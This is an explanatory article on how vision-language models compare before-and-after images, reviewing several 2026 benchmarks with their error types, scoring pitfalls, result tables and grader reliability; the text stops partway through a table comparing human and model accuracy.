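# How vision-language models fail to spot differences between two images

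## What comparing two images requires, and how errors are counted

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. One use is comparing two images, usually from before and after an action. The model describes what changed, and its answer is used to check the work of a robot, a software agent that operates a screen, or a program that edits photographs.

When a robot is told to close a kitchen drawer, a VLM may be asked whether the drawer closed, based on one photograph taken before the robot moves and another taken after it stops. To answer, the model has to find the drawer in each picture, match the two, judge how far the drawer is open in each, and keep track of which picture came first. It also has to ignore other differences, such as the new position of the robot's arm and a slight change in the light. Agents that work on web pages have a similar task. Zhang,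 Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *DiffSpot*, a test that uses screenshots of web pages, that such a system must establish which visual property changed, where, and whether the change stayed within the intended element.

### How two images reach the model

A VLM has two main parts, a visual encoder and a language model. The encoder divides a picture into a grid of small patches and computes a vector for each one, a list of numbers that represents what the patch shows in the context of the rest of the picture. These vectors, called visual tokens, join the text in one long sequence. In the drawer case, the sequence might contain the tokens of the first photograph, then those of the second, then the words of the question. The language model processes the sequence and produces an answer.

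*Stateful Visual Encoders for Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes separate encoding as the dominant design among open-weight VLMs, whose parameters anyone can download. The encoder processes each image alone, and the language model compares the results later. No step subtracts one photograph from the other. *TestHallVQA* (2026) gives the details for Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, two generations of models from Alibaba. The software may pack the tokens of several images together for speed, but a mask stops the tokens of one image from drawing on those of another. Positions inside the encoder also restart for each image, so the encoder cannot use the order of the photographs. It therefore turns the "after" photograph into the same vectors whether or not there is a "before" photograph.

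That leaves attention, the mechanism through which a token in the language model collects information from other tokens. A token can collect information only from earlier tokens, so the tokens that show the drawer in the second photograph can retrieve information about the drawer in the first, but not the other way round. According to *Seen but Unsaid* (2026), a small set of attention heads, the parallel units that make up the mechanism, carries out the comparison. The paper also cites experiments in which image tokens inside the language model supported the correct match between two pictures even though the model's answer was wrong. So a model that fails to mention that a drawer closed may have received the evidence but failed to compare the images or report the difference. Outsiders can't tell how far this account applies to closed models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, because their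 makers publish too little about the designs.

### Earlier systems that did subtract

The task predates the VLMs that now attempt it, and the first researchers to set it used a separate program to locate the differences for their captioning model. Jhamtani and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2018), in *Learning to Describe Differences Between Pairs of Similar Images*, collected 13,192 pairs of surveillance-camera frames, the Spot-the-Diff dataset, and paid online workers to describe all the differences they saw. The program compared each pixel's colour with that of the corresponding pixel in the other frame, marked the pixels that differed by more than a threshold, and grouped them into clusters that roughly matched objects. The model then picked clusters and wrote a sentence about each. This works because a surveillance camera hardly moves, and the program corrected the few small shifts.

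Once a camera moves, most edges land on different pixels, and the subtraction marks nearly everything as changed. Park, Darrell and Rohrbach (2019), in *Robust Change Captioning*, therefore built CLEVR-Change, a set of almost 80,000 pairs of computer-rendered scenes of simple geometric objects. The viewpoint shifts in every pair, but only half the pairs contain a change in the scene itself. Their model, DUDA, also uses subtraction, but only after an image-recognition network has converted each picture into a grid of features. It subtracts the "before" features from the "after" features to help locate the change.

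Researchers used each dataset's image pairs to train captioning models specialised for this task. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Img-Diff*, credit a later system, VIXEN, with the first use of a multimodal language model for the task. A general-purpose VLM with a standard encoder receives neither the difference mask nor the subtracted features, so it has to learn an equivalent operation from its training data.

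### Kinds of error

If the robot closed the drawer but the model answers that the two photographs show the same scene, the model has missed a change. If the robot never reached the drawer but the model reports it closed, the model has hallucinated a change.

Other answers are partly right. An answer may identify the right object but the wrong change, for instance that the front of the drawer became darker. It may also get the kind of change right but reverse the direction, for instance that the drawer opened when it closed. Reversals do the most harm when the robot makes a mistake. If the robot pulls the drawer further out instead of closing it, a reversed answer makes the failure look like a success.

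If the camera slips on its mount between photographs, the drawer appears in a different part of the second one. A model that reports that the drawer moved has mistaken a change in viewpoint for a change in the scene. The photographs do differ, so the model hasn't invented a difference. Park and colleagues found that DUDA's most common mistake was the opposite, treating a real change as only a change in viewpoint.

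The early captioning models already made several of these errors. Jhamtani and Berg-Kirkpatrick report that models described a red car as a "blue car", said objects had "appeared" when they had disappeared, and described a truck as gone when it had only moved. Wan, Zheng and Chang (2026) used the same kinds of error as wrong answers in *VDIFF-BENCH*, a multiple-choice test. They instructed two strong models to write false descriptions by reversing a direction, attaching the true change to a nearby object or substituting another plausible attribute. A human expert then rewrote or discarded the weak ones. A model that wrongly picks "no difference" has missed the change, while one that picks a false description either detected some difference but chose the wrong change, or guessed.

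Tests differ in how they score partly right answers. *DiffCap-Bench* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives them their own category by classifying each real difference as correctly described, wrongly described or missed. It counts hallucinations separately. Zhang and colleagues give one verdict per pair and credit an answer only if it identifies the actual alteration, so an answer that names the right button but the wrong property gets no credit.

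### Recall, false alarms and chance

Recall is the share of real changes that the model correctly identifies. The false-alarm rate is the share of control pairs, in which nothing changed, where the model reports a change. A test can measure the false-alarm rate only if it includes control pairs. Zhang and colleagues made their control pairs by rendering the same web page twice, while Spot-the-Diff has none by design.

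Neither rate is very informative on its own. For example, a test could use 200 pairs of drawer photographs, with the drawer moved in 100 of them, and the model would only have to answer whether something changed.

| The model's behaviour | "Changed" answers on 100 changed pairs | "Changed" answers on 100 unchanged pairs | Recall | False-alarm rate | Correct answers out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
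| Always answers "no difference" | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 100 |
| Always answers "changed" | 100 | 100 | 100% | 100% | 100 |
| Tosses a coin | 50 | 50 | 50% | 50% | 100 |
| Compares, cautiously | 40 | 2 | 40% | 2% | 138 |

The model in the first row has a false-alarm rate of zero but never detects a difference. The model in the second row has perfect recall, but would lose it if the test asked what had changed. Both are right half the time, the same as the coin.

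Real models come close to the first row. Zhang and colleagues tested two open-weight models, InternVL3.5-30B-A3B and Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct, on 500 unchanged pairs, and neither reported a false difference. Their recall on the 3,900 changed pairs was only 4.2% and 5.1%, so they avoided false differences mostly because they rarely report any difference at all.

The same test shows why overall accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, can mislead. With 3,900 changed pairs and 500 unchanged ones, a model that always answers "no difference" is right 11.4% of the time. If the two numbers were swapped, the same model would be right 88.6% of the time. Recall and the false-alarm rate do not depend on the proportion of changed to unchanged pairs, because each is calculated from only one kind of pair. However, how far to trust a judge's verdict does depend on that proportion.

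Wei and colleagues calculate a "hallucination rate" by dividing the number of differences a model invents by the number of real ones. Their pairs all contain real differences, 6.25 on average. If a pair has six real differences and the model describes three correctly, gets one wrong, omits two and invents one more, its recall is 3/6, or 50%, and its hallucination rate is 1/6, or 17%. In a pair with a single real difference, one invention would give a rate of 100%, and three would give 300%. For two identical images, the formula would divide by zero. A 17% hallucination rate therefore describes different behaviour from a 17% false-alarm rate.

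Chance level is the score a model would get without looking at the images. For a yes-or-no question on a balanced set, it is 50%. Chance level is close to zero when the model must describe the change in its own words, because a blind guess is unlikely to name both the right button and the right property.

The chance level is harder to set for multiple-choice questions. Wan and colleagues give four options per question, so a uniform guess is right 25% of the time. But every pair in their test contains a change, so the option "no difference" is always wrong, and a guesser who knew this would score 33.3%. They also tried a baseline that used only the capitalisation and punctuation of the options. It scored 38.2% overall, 57.6% on changes of position and 61.2% on objects that had appeared or disappeared. A score of 60% on that last category would therefore be no evidence that a model had compared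 the images.

### Why shared words are a poor measure

The 2018 and 2019 studies both scored a model's sentence by its similarity to reference captions, mainly by counting shared words and phrases. They did not report recall in this sense. BLEU, one of the standard measures, counts the sequences of words that the two texts share, and BLEU-4 counts sequences of up to four words.

Word overlap with a reference caption is an unreliable measure of whether an answer is correct. If the reference is "the top drawer is now closed", the answer "the top drawer is now open" shares five of its six words but gets the change backwards, while "someone has pushed it shut" is correct and shares none. Wei and colleagues make the same criticism, noting that descriptions of a raised left hand and a raised right hand can receive similar scores.

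Researchers knew of the weakness before the task existed. In *SPICE*, Anderson, Fernando and colleagues (2016) gave the example of two single-image captions, one about a girl standing on top of a tennis court and the other about a giraffe standing on top of a green field, which score as similar because they share five words in a row. They proposed a measure, also called SPICE, that breaks each sentence into objects, attributes and relations and compares those. They then checked the measures against people's judgements of the entries in a 2015 captioning competition. BLEU-4 had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of an entry's captions that people rated at least as good as a human's, while SPICE had a correlation of 0.88. Park and colleagues used SPICE alongside the older measures, but it only partly solves the problem for image pairs, because an answer that names the drawer and reverses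 the change still gets credit for naming the drawer.

Different people's descriptions of the same image pair also agree poorly on these measures. When Jhamtani and Berg-Kirkpatrick scored one worker's description against those of two others, BLEU-4 was 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their best model scored 0.085 when it wrote single sentences. The two figures come from different set-ups, so they do not show that the model matches people. But because people score so close to a model that confuses "appeared" with "disappeared", BLEU-4 is little use for judging whether either saw the change.

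Before testing their models on Spot-the-Diff, Jiao and colleagues trained them for two further rounds on that dataset's captions. This may well make a model better at spotting differences, but it also teaches the phrasing of the reference captions, so a higher word-overlap score could come from either.

The newer tests check the content of an answer instead. Wei and colleagues have a language model compare each answer with a list of differences verified by human experts. It first looks for the listed differences in the answer, then for claims in the answer that the list does not support. Wan and colleagues object that such judges have their own biases, and prefer multiple-choice questions with a fixed answer key. Their format removes the judge, but one of the options correctly describes the change, so the model only has to recognise it.

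## Tests in which the model must list what changed

A model asked to describe the differences in its own words must find each change and recognise what kind it is, without being told whether there are any. Zhang and colleagues published DiffSpot in May 2026 to measure this on web pages, where they could set the kind and size of every change in advance.

### How DiffSpot makes its image pairs

Many earlier tests relied on people to compare two pictures and write down the differences. People tend to notice large or meaningful changes, so the answer keys often omit subtle ones. Zhang and colleagues instead chose each difference before making the pictures, which were screenshots of web pages. They changed one property of one element in a page's CSS, the code that sets how each element looks, such as the colour of a button or the space between two lines. They took a screenshot before and after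 the edit, and used the record of the edit as the answer key.

Of the 13 properties used, five concern text: its weight, size, letter spacing, line height and wording. Three concern colour: an element's shade, opacity and gradient direction. Three concern layout: an element's position, the padding or gaps around it, and how items are spread along a row. The last two are border colour and corner roundness.

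Each property has three levels of difficulty (easy, medium and hard), which depend only on the size of the edit. For letter spacing, the gap between characters changes by 0.20, 0.12 or 0.06 of the font size, so the smallest edit to 16-pixel text changes the gap by about one pixel. For wording, the edit replaces five or more characters, two to four, or one. For most other properties, the edit moves the value along the scale of presets in Tailwind, a style library, by three to five steps for an easy pair, two for a medium one and one for a hard one.

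An edit to the code may change nothing on the screen because another rule overrides it, or it may alter half the screenshot because a larger heading pushes everything below it down the page. To exclude both cases, the team used the browser to find the rectangle that the edited element occupies and compared the two screenshots pixel by pixel. They kept a pair only if some pixels inside the rectangle had changed and none outside it had. This makes the answer key reliable, but it also removes a clue that ordinary edits often give. When a designer increases a paragraph's line spacing, for example, the text below it usually moves too, but no pair in DiffSpot shows this movement.

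After further filtering, 20,629 candidate pairs remained. The team drew 100 for each combination of property and level (3,900 changed pairs in total) and added 500 pairs with no change.

Zhang and colleagues gave every model the same instructions. They told it that a change "may have been made", asked for all differences however small, warned it against guessing, and supplied a sentence to use if there was nothing to report. They avoided saying that a change had been made because, they write, doing so leads models to invent one when the screenshots are identical.

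### What 13 models found

Zhang and colleagues tested four proprietary and nine open-weight models. Versions with "Thinking" in their names write out their reasoning before they answer. Doing so raised accuracy for the larger Qwen3-VL model but not for the smaller one.

| Model | Recall, easy | Recall, medium | Recall, hard | Recall, all changed pairs | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
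| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.5% | 38.9% | 22.7% | 40.7% | 1.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 54.2% | 36.4% | 18.6% | 36.4% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.5% | 32.5% | 18.2% | 34.4% | 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.2% | 30.5% | 21.8% | 31.2% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.8% | 30.5% | 12.2% | 30.5% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3.5-VL-397B | 45.1% | 31.5% | 13.7% | 30.1% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 30.1% | 17.3% | 10.5% | 19.3% | 1.2% |
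| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 24.5% | 17.6% | 9.3% | 17.1% | 24.2% |
| GLM-4.6V | 17.0% | 10.9% | 5.5% | 11.2% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-Thinking | 16.5% | 8.8% | 3.8% | 9.7% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-Instruct | 14.5% | 9.0% | 4.5% | 9.3% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct | 9.6% | 3.0% | 2.6% | 5.1% | 0.0% |
| InternVL3.5-30B-A3B | 4.7% | 3.9% | 3.8% | 4.2% | 0.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest recall, finding 40.7% of the changes. No model reached 23% at the hardest level. The models' ranking also depends on the size of the edit. GPT-5.4 scored almost eight points higher than Claude Opus 4.7 on the easy pairs but almost ten points lower on the hard ones. Zhang and colleagues give no human score for the same pairs, so it isn't clear how many of the smallest edits a careful person would see.

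A partly right answer counts as a miss in this test, so the models may have noticed some difference even in pairs scored as misses. The paper does not give the share of changed pairs in which a model reported any difference at all, which must be at least as high as its recall. That share would be more useful than recall for a judge that only has to decide whether something changed. The same models also scored higher when Wan and colleagues asked them only to pick the right description from a list.

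### Noticing changes and not inventing them

False-alarm rates ranged from 0% to 24.2%. The two models at 0% were the ones that rarely reported any difference. InternVL's recall hardly depended on the size of the edit. It identified 4.7% of the easy changes and 3.8% of the hard ones. For every other model, recall fell by nearly half or more from the easy changes to the hard ones.

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 each raised a false alarm on only two of the 500 no-change pairs (0.4%) and still identified about 30% of the real changes. That is too few false alarms to rank them below the two models that raised none.

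GLM-4.6V-Flash reported a change on nearly a quarter of DiffSpot's identical pairs, while the larger GLM-4.6V did so on 0.4%. Flash still has the higher overall accuracy, 23.8% against 21.2%, because it finds more of the real changes, and nearly nine in ten pairs contain one. If half the pairs were identical, GLM-4.6V would be right on about 55% of all pairs and Flash on about 46%. A program that always answered "no difference" would score 50%, higher than Flash and both 30B versions of Qwen3-VL.

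Among the top models in the table, higher recall sometimes comes with more false alarms. Kimi K2.5 identified about five percentage points more of the changes than Claude Opus 4.7, but raised false alarms on 64 no-change pairs, compared with Claude's two. Gemini 3.1 Pro had higher recall than Kimi and raised only eight false alarms, so a model that is better at comparing images can make fewer errors of both kinds. To measure how many more false alarms a given model raises when it catches more changes, researchers would have to run it with more and less cautious instructions, but DiffSpot uses only one set.

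Zhang and colleagues conclude that only three proprietary models combine recall above 30% with a false-alarm rate below 5%, and that no open-weight model does. In their own results, however, the open-weight model Qwen3.5-VL-397B narrowly qualifies, with a recall of 30.1% and a false-alarm rate of 3.4%.

The scoring also gives full credit to any answer on a changed pair that includes the real change, even if the answer lists several imaginary changes too. A model could therefore raise its recall by listing many guesses. The false-alarm rate would reveal some of this guessing, but it records only whether a model invented a change on a no-change pair, not how many it invented.

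DiffSpot's no-change pairs are cleaner than those a working system would meet, because the two screenshots match to the pixel. In *Beyond Pixel Diffs*, Zhang, Le and colleagues (2026) used more realistic controls. Their dataset has 9,906 pairs of web screenshots, including 1,323 in which the only difference is one a software tester would want to ignore, such as a slight shift in position or a new date. The correct answer for these pairs is "no change". They tested two small VLMs from an older generation on the held-out test pairs. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct reported a change on 78% of the pairs with an ignorable difference and 79% of those with a meaningful one, so its answers were almost no help in telling the two kinds apart. Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct reported a change on only 0.4% of the ignorable pairs but missed 34% of the meaningful changes.

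Those false alarms differ from DiffSpot's because the model may have described a real difference. Reporting a small colour adjustment counts as a false alarm in this set but as a correct answer in DiffSpot. Anyone who uses a VLM to check screens has to decide whether it should report such changes, and tell the model.

### Which changes models see

Results varied widely with the kind of change. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified 87.0% of the edits that spread items differently along a row, which move whole rows of text. Line height was among the hardest properties. Changing it moves the lines of a paragraph slightly closer together or further apart, while the words, font and colours stay the same. Seven of the 13 models identified at most 4.0% of line-height edits.

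Claude Opus 4.7 reached 70.3% on altered wording, which a model can find by reading the two pages, but no model got above 26.7% on gradients. The best model varied by property, so Gemini, which led overall, is not the best choice for every kind of check. The subject of the page mattered much less. Averaged over the models, recall across the 15 categories ranged from 18.2% on entertainment sites to 25.3% on portfolio sites.

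Every model did better with larger edits, and the mix of properties does not explain this, because each level of difficulty contains the same 13 properties in equal numbers. But size does not explain why some properties are harder than others. Zhang and colleagues calculated how much of the page changed, on average, for each property and compared this with the average recall of the 13 models. The correlation was −0.08, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. Models often found edits to wording and position, which changed few pixels, and usually missed gradient and line-height edits, which changed more.

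The team then tried a measure of difference based more on what the images mean. They used CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions, to convert each screenshot into a vector, and measured the distance between the two vectors. This distance did not predict recall either, with a correlation of 0.06. The distances for all 13 properties fell within a narrow range, which suggests that features learned from captions barely capture edits of this kind. This is plausible because few captions mention line spacing.

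Both correlations are based on only 13 points, one per property. If we treat the properties as a random sample, the 95% interval around −0.08 runs from about −0.6 to 0.5. The result is good evidence against size as the main explanation, but it does not rule out a moderate effect.

Zhang and colleagues think that difficulty depends on whether a model can perceive and name the property that changed. Missing technical vocabulary is unlikely to be the main obstacle, because the grading accepts everyday descriptions, such as "there is more empty space around the text" for a change in padding. The experiment cannot show whether a model failed to see a paragraph's looser spacing or saw it and didn't mention it.

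### How reliable the grading is

A language model, gpt-oss-120b, graded the answers by comparing each one with the record of the edit, without seeing the screenshots. Its instructions included a rule for each property, with examples of acceptable and unacceptable wording, so that "thicker text" would count as a correct description of a heavier font.

The grading rule for opacity is looser than the rules for the other properties, which require the right direction of change. An element that becomes more transparent looks lighter on a white background and darker on a black one. The grader could not see the background, so the opacity rule accepts either answer. This may have raised Kimi K2.5's recall on opacity, which was 58.3%.

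Zhang and colleagues checked the grader by having Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-VL-397B grade all the answers again. Each pair of graders had a Cohen's kappa of 0.92 to 0.94. This measure of agreement corrects for chance and equals 1 when two graders always agree. All three graders ranked the 13 models in the same order, even though two of them were grading their own answers as well as those of other models.

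The team also asked three volunteers to review 477 verdicts. Each volunteer saw the screenshots, the model's answer, the true edit, and the grader's verdict and reasoning. Individually, they agreed with the grader in 87.2%, 95.4% and 97.1% of cases, and at least two of the three agreed with it in 97.1%. Seeing the grader's reasoning may have swayed the volunteers, so independent grading would have been a stronger test.

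All three volunteers rejected the grader's verdict in only five cases (1.0%). Zhang and colleagues treat this as an upper bound on the grader's error rate, but it is closer to a lower bound because it excludes every error that even one volunteer missed. The majority vote suggests an error rate of about 3%, which hardly affects a recall of 40.7% but is nearly as large as InternVL's recall of 4.2%.

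### Pictures with several differences

DiffSpot covers only web pages, mostly in English, and each changed pair contains a single edit. DiffCap-Bench, by Wei and colleagues, has more varied images and several differences in most pairs. The team gathered web images, video frames, advertisements and posters, and added composites from a graphic design program and scenes from 3D software. The set has 1,075 pairs with 6,713 differences. Three VLMs drafted the lists of differences, and human experts corrected or rejected entries and added what the models had missed.

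Besides recall and the hallucination rate, Wei and colleagues report precision. It is the share of a model's claims that are right, once the grader has set aside doubtful cases and true details that are missing from the list. These are the results for eight of the models:

| Model | Recall | Precision | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.9% | 93.6% | 2.6% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 71.8% | 76.0% | 37.7% |
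| GPT 5.2 | 70.5% | 85.2% | 12.0% |
| Grok 4.2 Beta | 63.5% | 81.1% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3VL-32B-Instruct | 62.7% | 67.7% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3VL-8B-Instruct | 56.4% | 74.7% | 26.1% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 53.3% | 65.6% | 51.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 51.1% | 60.0% | 62.6% |

Recall is much higher than in DiffSpot. The sets are too different to compare directly, but a new background or a missing person is easier to spot and name than a slightly rounder corner.

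The version of InternVL3.5 tested in DiffSpot never invented a difference on 500 identical pairs, while the two versions in DiffCap-Bench invented more than one for every two real ones. The versions differ in size, but the instructions probably matter more. In DiffCap-Bench, Wei and colleagues asked for the changes "required to transform an original image into a target image", which implies that there are some, as there were in every pair. DiffSpot's instructions allowed the answer "no visible differences". A model's low false-alarm rate under one set of instructions is therefore a poor guide to its rate under another.

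Kimi 2.5 and GPT 5.2 found a similar share of the real differences, but Kimi reported three times as many false ones. Larger models did not always do better. The 32B version of Qwen3VL found more real differences than the 8B version but also reported more false ones. Wei and colleagues suspect that this is because larger models write longer and more detailed answers. The larger version of InternVL3.5 found more real differences and reported fewer false ones than the smaller version.

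In one example from an older set of edited photographs, the editor had removed a person from the background. InternVL3.5-8B did not mention the person and hallucinated a different change, writing that the image had become "slightly sharper". Gemini 3 Pro and GPT 5.2 noticed that the person was gone.

The models did worse on changes to people's faces and bodies than on changes to the background. Wei and colleagues measured this with F1, which combines recall and precision and is low if either is low. GPT 5.2 scored 89.0% on backgrounds and 30.0% on facial expressions, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 89.4% and 72.1%. No open-weight model reached 70% on expressions or on actions and poses.

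Gemini 3 Pro was one of the three models that proposed differences for this test's answer key, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers. Experts checked every proposal, but differences that Gemini 3 Pro could see were still more likely to reach the key, which may have raised that model's recall. To check the ranking, six people rated the answers of six models on 100 pairs. Their ranking by overall quality closely matched the ranking by F1, with a rank correlation of 0.94. The correlation for hallucinations was 0.83. These results support the order of the models more than the size of Gemini's lead.

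Mistakes in these lists can also affect models trained on them. Wei and colleagues had five open-weight models describe the differences in 300,000 image pairs, then trained a separate copy of the same image editor on each model's descriptions. The copy trained on descriptions from Qwen3VL-32B-Thinking, the best of the five on DiffCap-Bench, scored 2.98 on an editing test. The other four copies scored between 2.11 and 2.21.

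Neither DiffCap-Bench nor DiffSpot shows how often models reverse a change, for example by saying that a drawer opened when it closed. In DiffCap-Bench, Wei and colleagues' grader puts reversals in the same category as wrong colours, objects and quantities, and this category appears in the results only through its effect on precision. DiffSpot counts a reversal as a miss.

### Whether the stated reasons match the images

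Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *SPD-Faith Bench*, tested whether the explanations models give for their answers fit the images. This matters because a reader may take a detailed explanation as a sign that the model compared the pictures. They recoloured, removed or moved objects in photographs of everyday scenes, and human annotators rejected the pairs with visible flaws. Of the 3,000 pairs, 2,000 contain one difference and 1,000 contain two to five. The 12 models tested include GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Pro, and most are a generation older than those in DiffSpot.

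For the pairs with one difference, Lv and colleagues asked each model in separate questions whether the two pictures were the same and whether they were different. GPT-4o contradicted itself by answering yes to both questions on 5.0% of the easy pairs and 22.8% of the hard ones, which have more objects and smaller changes. For Claude-4.5-Haiku, the rate rose from 16.5% to 37.5%. The researchers infer that when these models cannot detect the difference, they agree with whatever the question suggests. This fits the contrast between DiffSpot and DiffCap-Bench, where the instructions also seem to affect what models report.

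Some smaller models contradicted themselves less often on the hard pairs because they missed the changes more consistently. InternVL2.5-8B's contradiction rate fell from 32.5% on the easy pairs to 12.5% on the hard ones, where it said that the pictures were the same for 98.4% of pairs, although every pair contained a difference.

For pairs with several differences, the researchers first asked the model how many there were. They then repeated the model's number in a second prompt, such as "There are two differences in the picture. Can you find them?", and checked how many of the differences it described were real. GLM-4.5V did best, with 58.3% of its claims matching a real difference. The other 11 models each scored below 45%, so most of their claims were at least partly wrong. The method makes such errors more likely, because a model that has counted too many differences must either contradict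 its count or invent some. GPT-4o, one of the models tested, judged which claims matched.

The errors varied with the type of change. When a model reported that an object had disappeared, it was right at least 90% of the time, but most models found fewer than 40% of the removals. Reports that an object had moved were less often correct. GPT-4o found 59.1% of the moves, and 67.8% of the moves it reported were correct. The smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right about fewer than half of the moves it reported. Some of its incorrect reports may be removals or colour changes that it misdescribed as moves.

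Lv and colleagues conclude that models often detect a difference but explain it wrongly. They cite GLM-4.5V, which scored 92.5% for sensitivity to differences but only 58.3% for the accuracy of its claims. The comparison is hard to interpret because the paper defines the sensitivity score in two ways. The main text describes it as the rate at which a model detects any difference, but the appendix gives a formula for how close the model's count of differences comes to the true number. Under that formula, the score could never be lower than the share of image pairs for which the model's count was exactly right, but the reported score is lower for five of the 12 models.

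The paper's attention maps, which show the parts of the image the model drew on as it wrote, give more direct evidence. In some failures, the model paid almost no attention to the altered object. In others, it attended to the right object but described the wrong change, such as a move when the colour had changed. Even these cases do not prove that the model registered the correct change before it described a different one, because attention shows where the model took information from but not what it extracted.

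## Tests in which the model chooses among descriptions, with human scores

A model that chooses among descriptions only has to recognise the change, not find it and put it into words. The best models score much higher on these tests than on DiffSpot, but they still make many errors that people avoid.

### VDIFF-BENCH

Wan and colleagues published VDIFF-BENCH in September 2026. It has 1,756 questions about 1,543 image pairs. Each question offers one true description, two false ones and the statement that there is no difference. Some pairs come from older datasets, such as Spot-the-Diff, which uses surveillance frames, and others come from "find the difference" puzzles for children. The team made the rest by editing photographs.

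The questions cover ten categories of change. Six concern the content of the picture: position, motion, the colour of one region, things appearing or disappearing, things changing size or being replaced, and text. The other four, which Wan and colleagues call low-level, mostly affect the whole picture: its overall colour, noise, texture and brightness.

The team mostly used portraits to test changes in noise, overall colour and texture. They added noise by randomly changing every pixel's colour values, typically by up to about 15 steps on a scale of 256. They shifted the overall colour by at most 12 steps in each colour channel. To change the texture, they smoothed the skin until it looked like plastic, a fault people have complained about in AI photo editors.

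In the table below, "content" leaves out the questions about text, and an unusable answer counts as wrong.

| Model | All questions | Content | Low-level | Things that appear or disappear | Chose "no difference" (all questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.6% | 88.5% | 90.0% | 75.1% | 1.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 89.2% | 88.8% | 88.8% | 73.6% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 88.8% | 88.1% | 89.7% | 79.6% | 0.5% |
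| Doubao Seed 1.6 Vision | 87.7% | 88.8% | 84.8% | 72.6% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.4% | 83.5% | 85.1% | 61.7% | 5.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 84.2% | 84.1% | 82.8% | 64.2% | 5.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 67.3% | 82.0% | 40.7% | 68.7% | 21.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 67.3% | 57.5% | 44.8% | 12.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 58.0% | 70.6% | 33.3% | 53.2% | 24.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 48.9% | 69.7% | 16.0% | 52.7% | 36.8% |
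| LLaVA-OneVision-Qwen2-7B | 35.8% | 52.5% | 8.7% | 32.8% | 43.1% |

The top four models are too close to rank. The 95% interval for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 87.9% to 91.2%, overlaps with that of fourth-place Doubao Seed 1.6 Vision, 85.7% to 89.7%. Kimi K3 finished five points behind its predecessor K2.5, but it gave unusable answers to 5.2% of the questions, while K2.5 gave none.

Models with similar totals can have very different strengths. Grok 4.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are less than two points apart overall, but Grok answered more of the motion questions correctly (96.4% to Gemini's 81.9%) and far fewer of the noise questions (5.3% to 89.3%). Five models, including GPT-5.4 and both versions of Kimi, answered every noise question correctly.

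Grok chose "no difference" for 79.3% of the noise questions. When it picked a description, it was right about a quarter of the time, which is no better than guessing among the three. It answered only 15.3% of the texture questions correctly, but 87.1% of those about overall colour, so it does detect some low-level changes. Wan and colleagues suggest that training data or the visual encoder may explain such gaps. Software may also be shrinking or compressing the pictures before they reach the model, which would remove much of the noise and fine texture. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

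### Missed changes and wrong descriptions

The instructions ask for the option that describes "a real difference", so a model could have ruled out "no difference" without looking at the pictures. Even so, that option accounts for about 73% of the 11 models' wrong answers on low-level changes, calculated from the published rates. The share is between 77% and 91% for Grok 4.3 and the three small open-weight models, the four with the widest gaps between content and low-level changes. A judge built on one of these models would often approve an edited portrait with ruined skin texture because it would detect no change.

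The strongest models fail differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose "no difference" in only about a fifth of its errors on low-level changes. In most of the others, it picked a false description, such as one that reverses the direction of the change.

Questions about things that appear or disappear are the hardest for the leading models. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest on them, at 79.6%, whereas in seven other categories at least one model reached 90.8%. Many of these questions use surveillance frames or puzzle drawings, where the missing item is small and surrounded by many similar ones. In one example, a small bird near the top of the first image is missing from the second. GPT-5.4 chose the right description. A Gemini model chose "no difference", and three smaller models chose the description saying that the birds beside a plane had vanished.

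### What the scores leave out

Every pair in VDIFF-BENCH contains a change, so the benchmark cannot measure false alarms, and it favors a model that never answers "no difference". Gemini 3.5 Flash chose that answer on only 0.5% of the questions. It may have detected nearly every change, or it may rarely choose "no difference" even when two images match.

The wording of the options also gives away some answers. The baseline that used only capitalisation and punctuation scored 38.2% overall, higher than LLaVA-OneVision. It came within half a point of GPT-5.4 on things that appear or disappear and slightly outscored Gemini 2.5 Flash on position, so those two models' scores in these categories are weak evidence that they compared the images. This doubt matters little for Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on position, which was 88.6%.

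Wan and colleagues report no human scores, so some of the best models' remaining errors may be on questions that people would also get wrong, for example because a colour shift is barely visible.

### How people and models answer the same questions

Kim, Lee and Park measured human accuracy in *VLM-SubtleBench* (March 2026), a test with about 11,700 questions on ten types of difference. The images include everyday photographs, video frames, computer games, aerial views, factory products, chest X-rays and simple drawn shapes.

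Most of the questions name the thing to compare. A typical one is "In which image is the apple peeled more?", and the possible answers are the first and second images. The model has to judge the apple in both images, but it doesn't have to discover which object changed. Other questions offer several descriptions, as VDIFF-BENCH does.

People answered 1,000 of the questions, 100 of each type. They saw the two images side by side and could also switch between them. They averaged 95.5%. The best of the 12 models, GPT-5-thinking, averaged 77.8%, and random guessing would give 43.3%.

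Raw scores are hard to compare because the chance level varies by type. A simple correction is to assume that a model either finds the right answer or picks one at random. If *s* is its score and *c* the chance level, both as fractions, the share of questions it answers correctly without guessing is (*s* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). The last column gives this share for GPT-5-thinking.

| Type of difference | Chance | People | GPT-5-thinking | Share known after correction |
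|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of an emotion | 50.0% | 93.0% | 93.1% | 86% |
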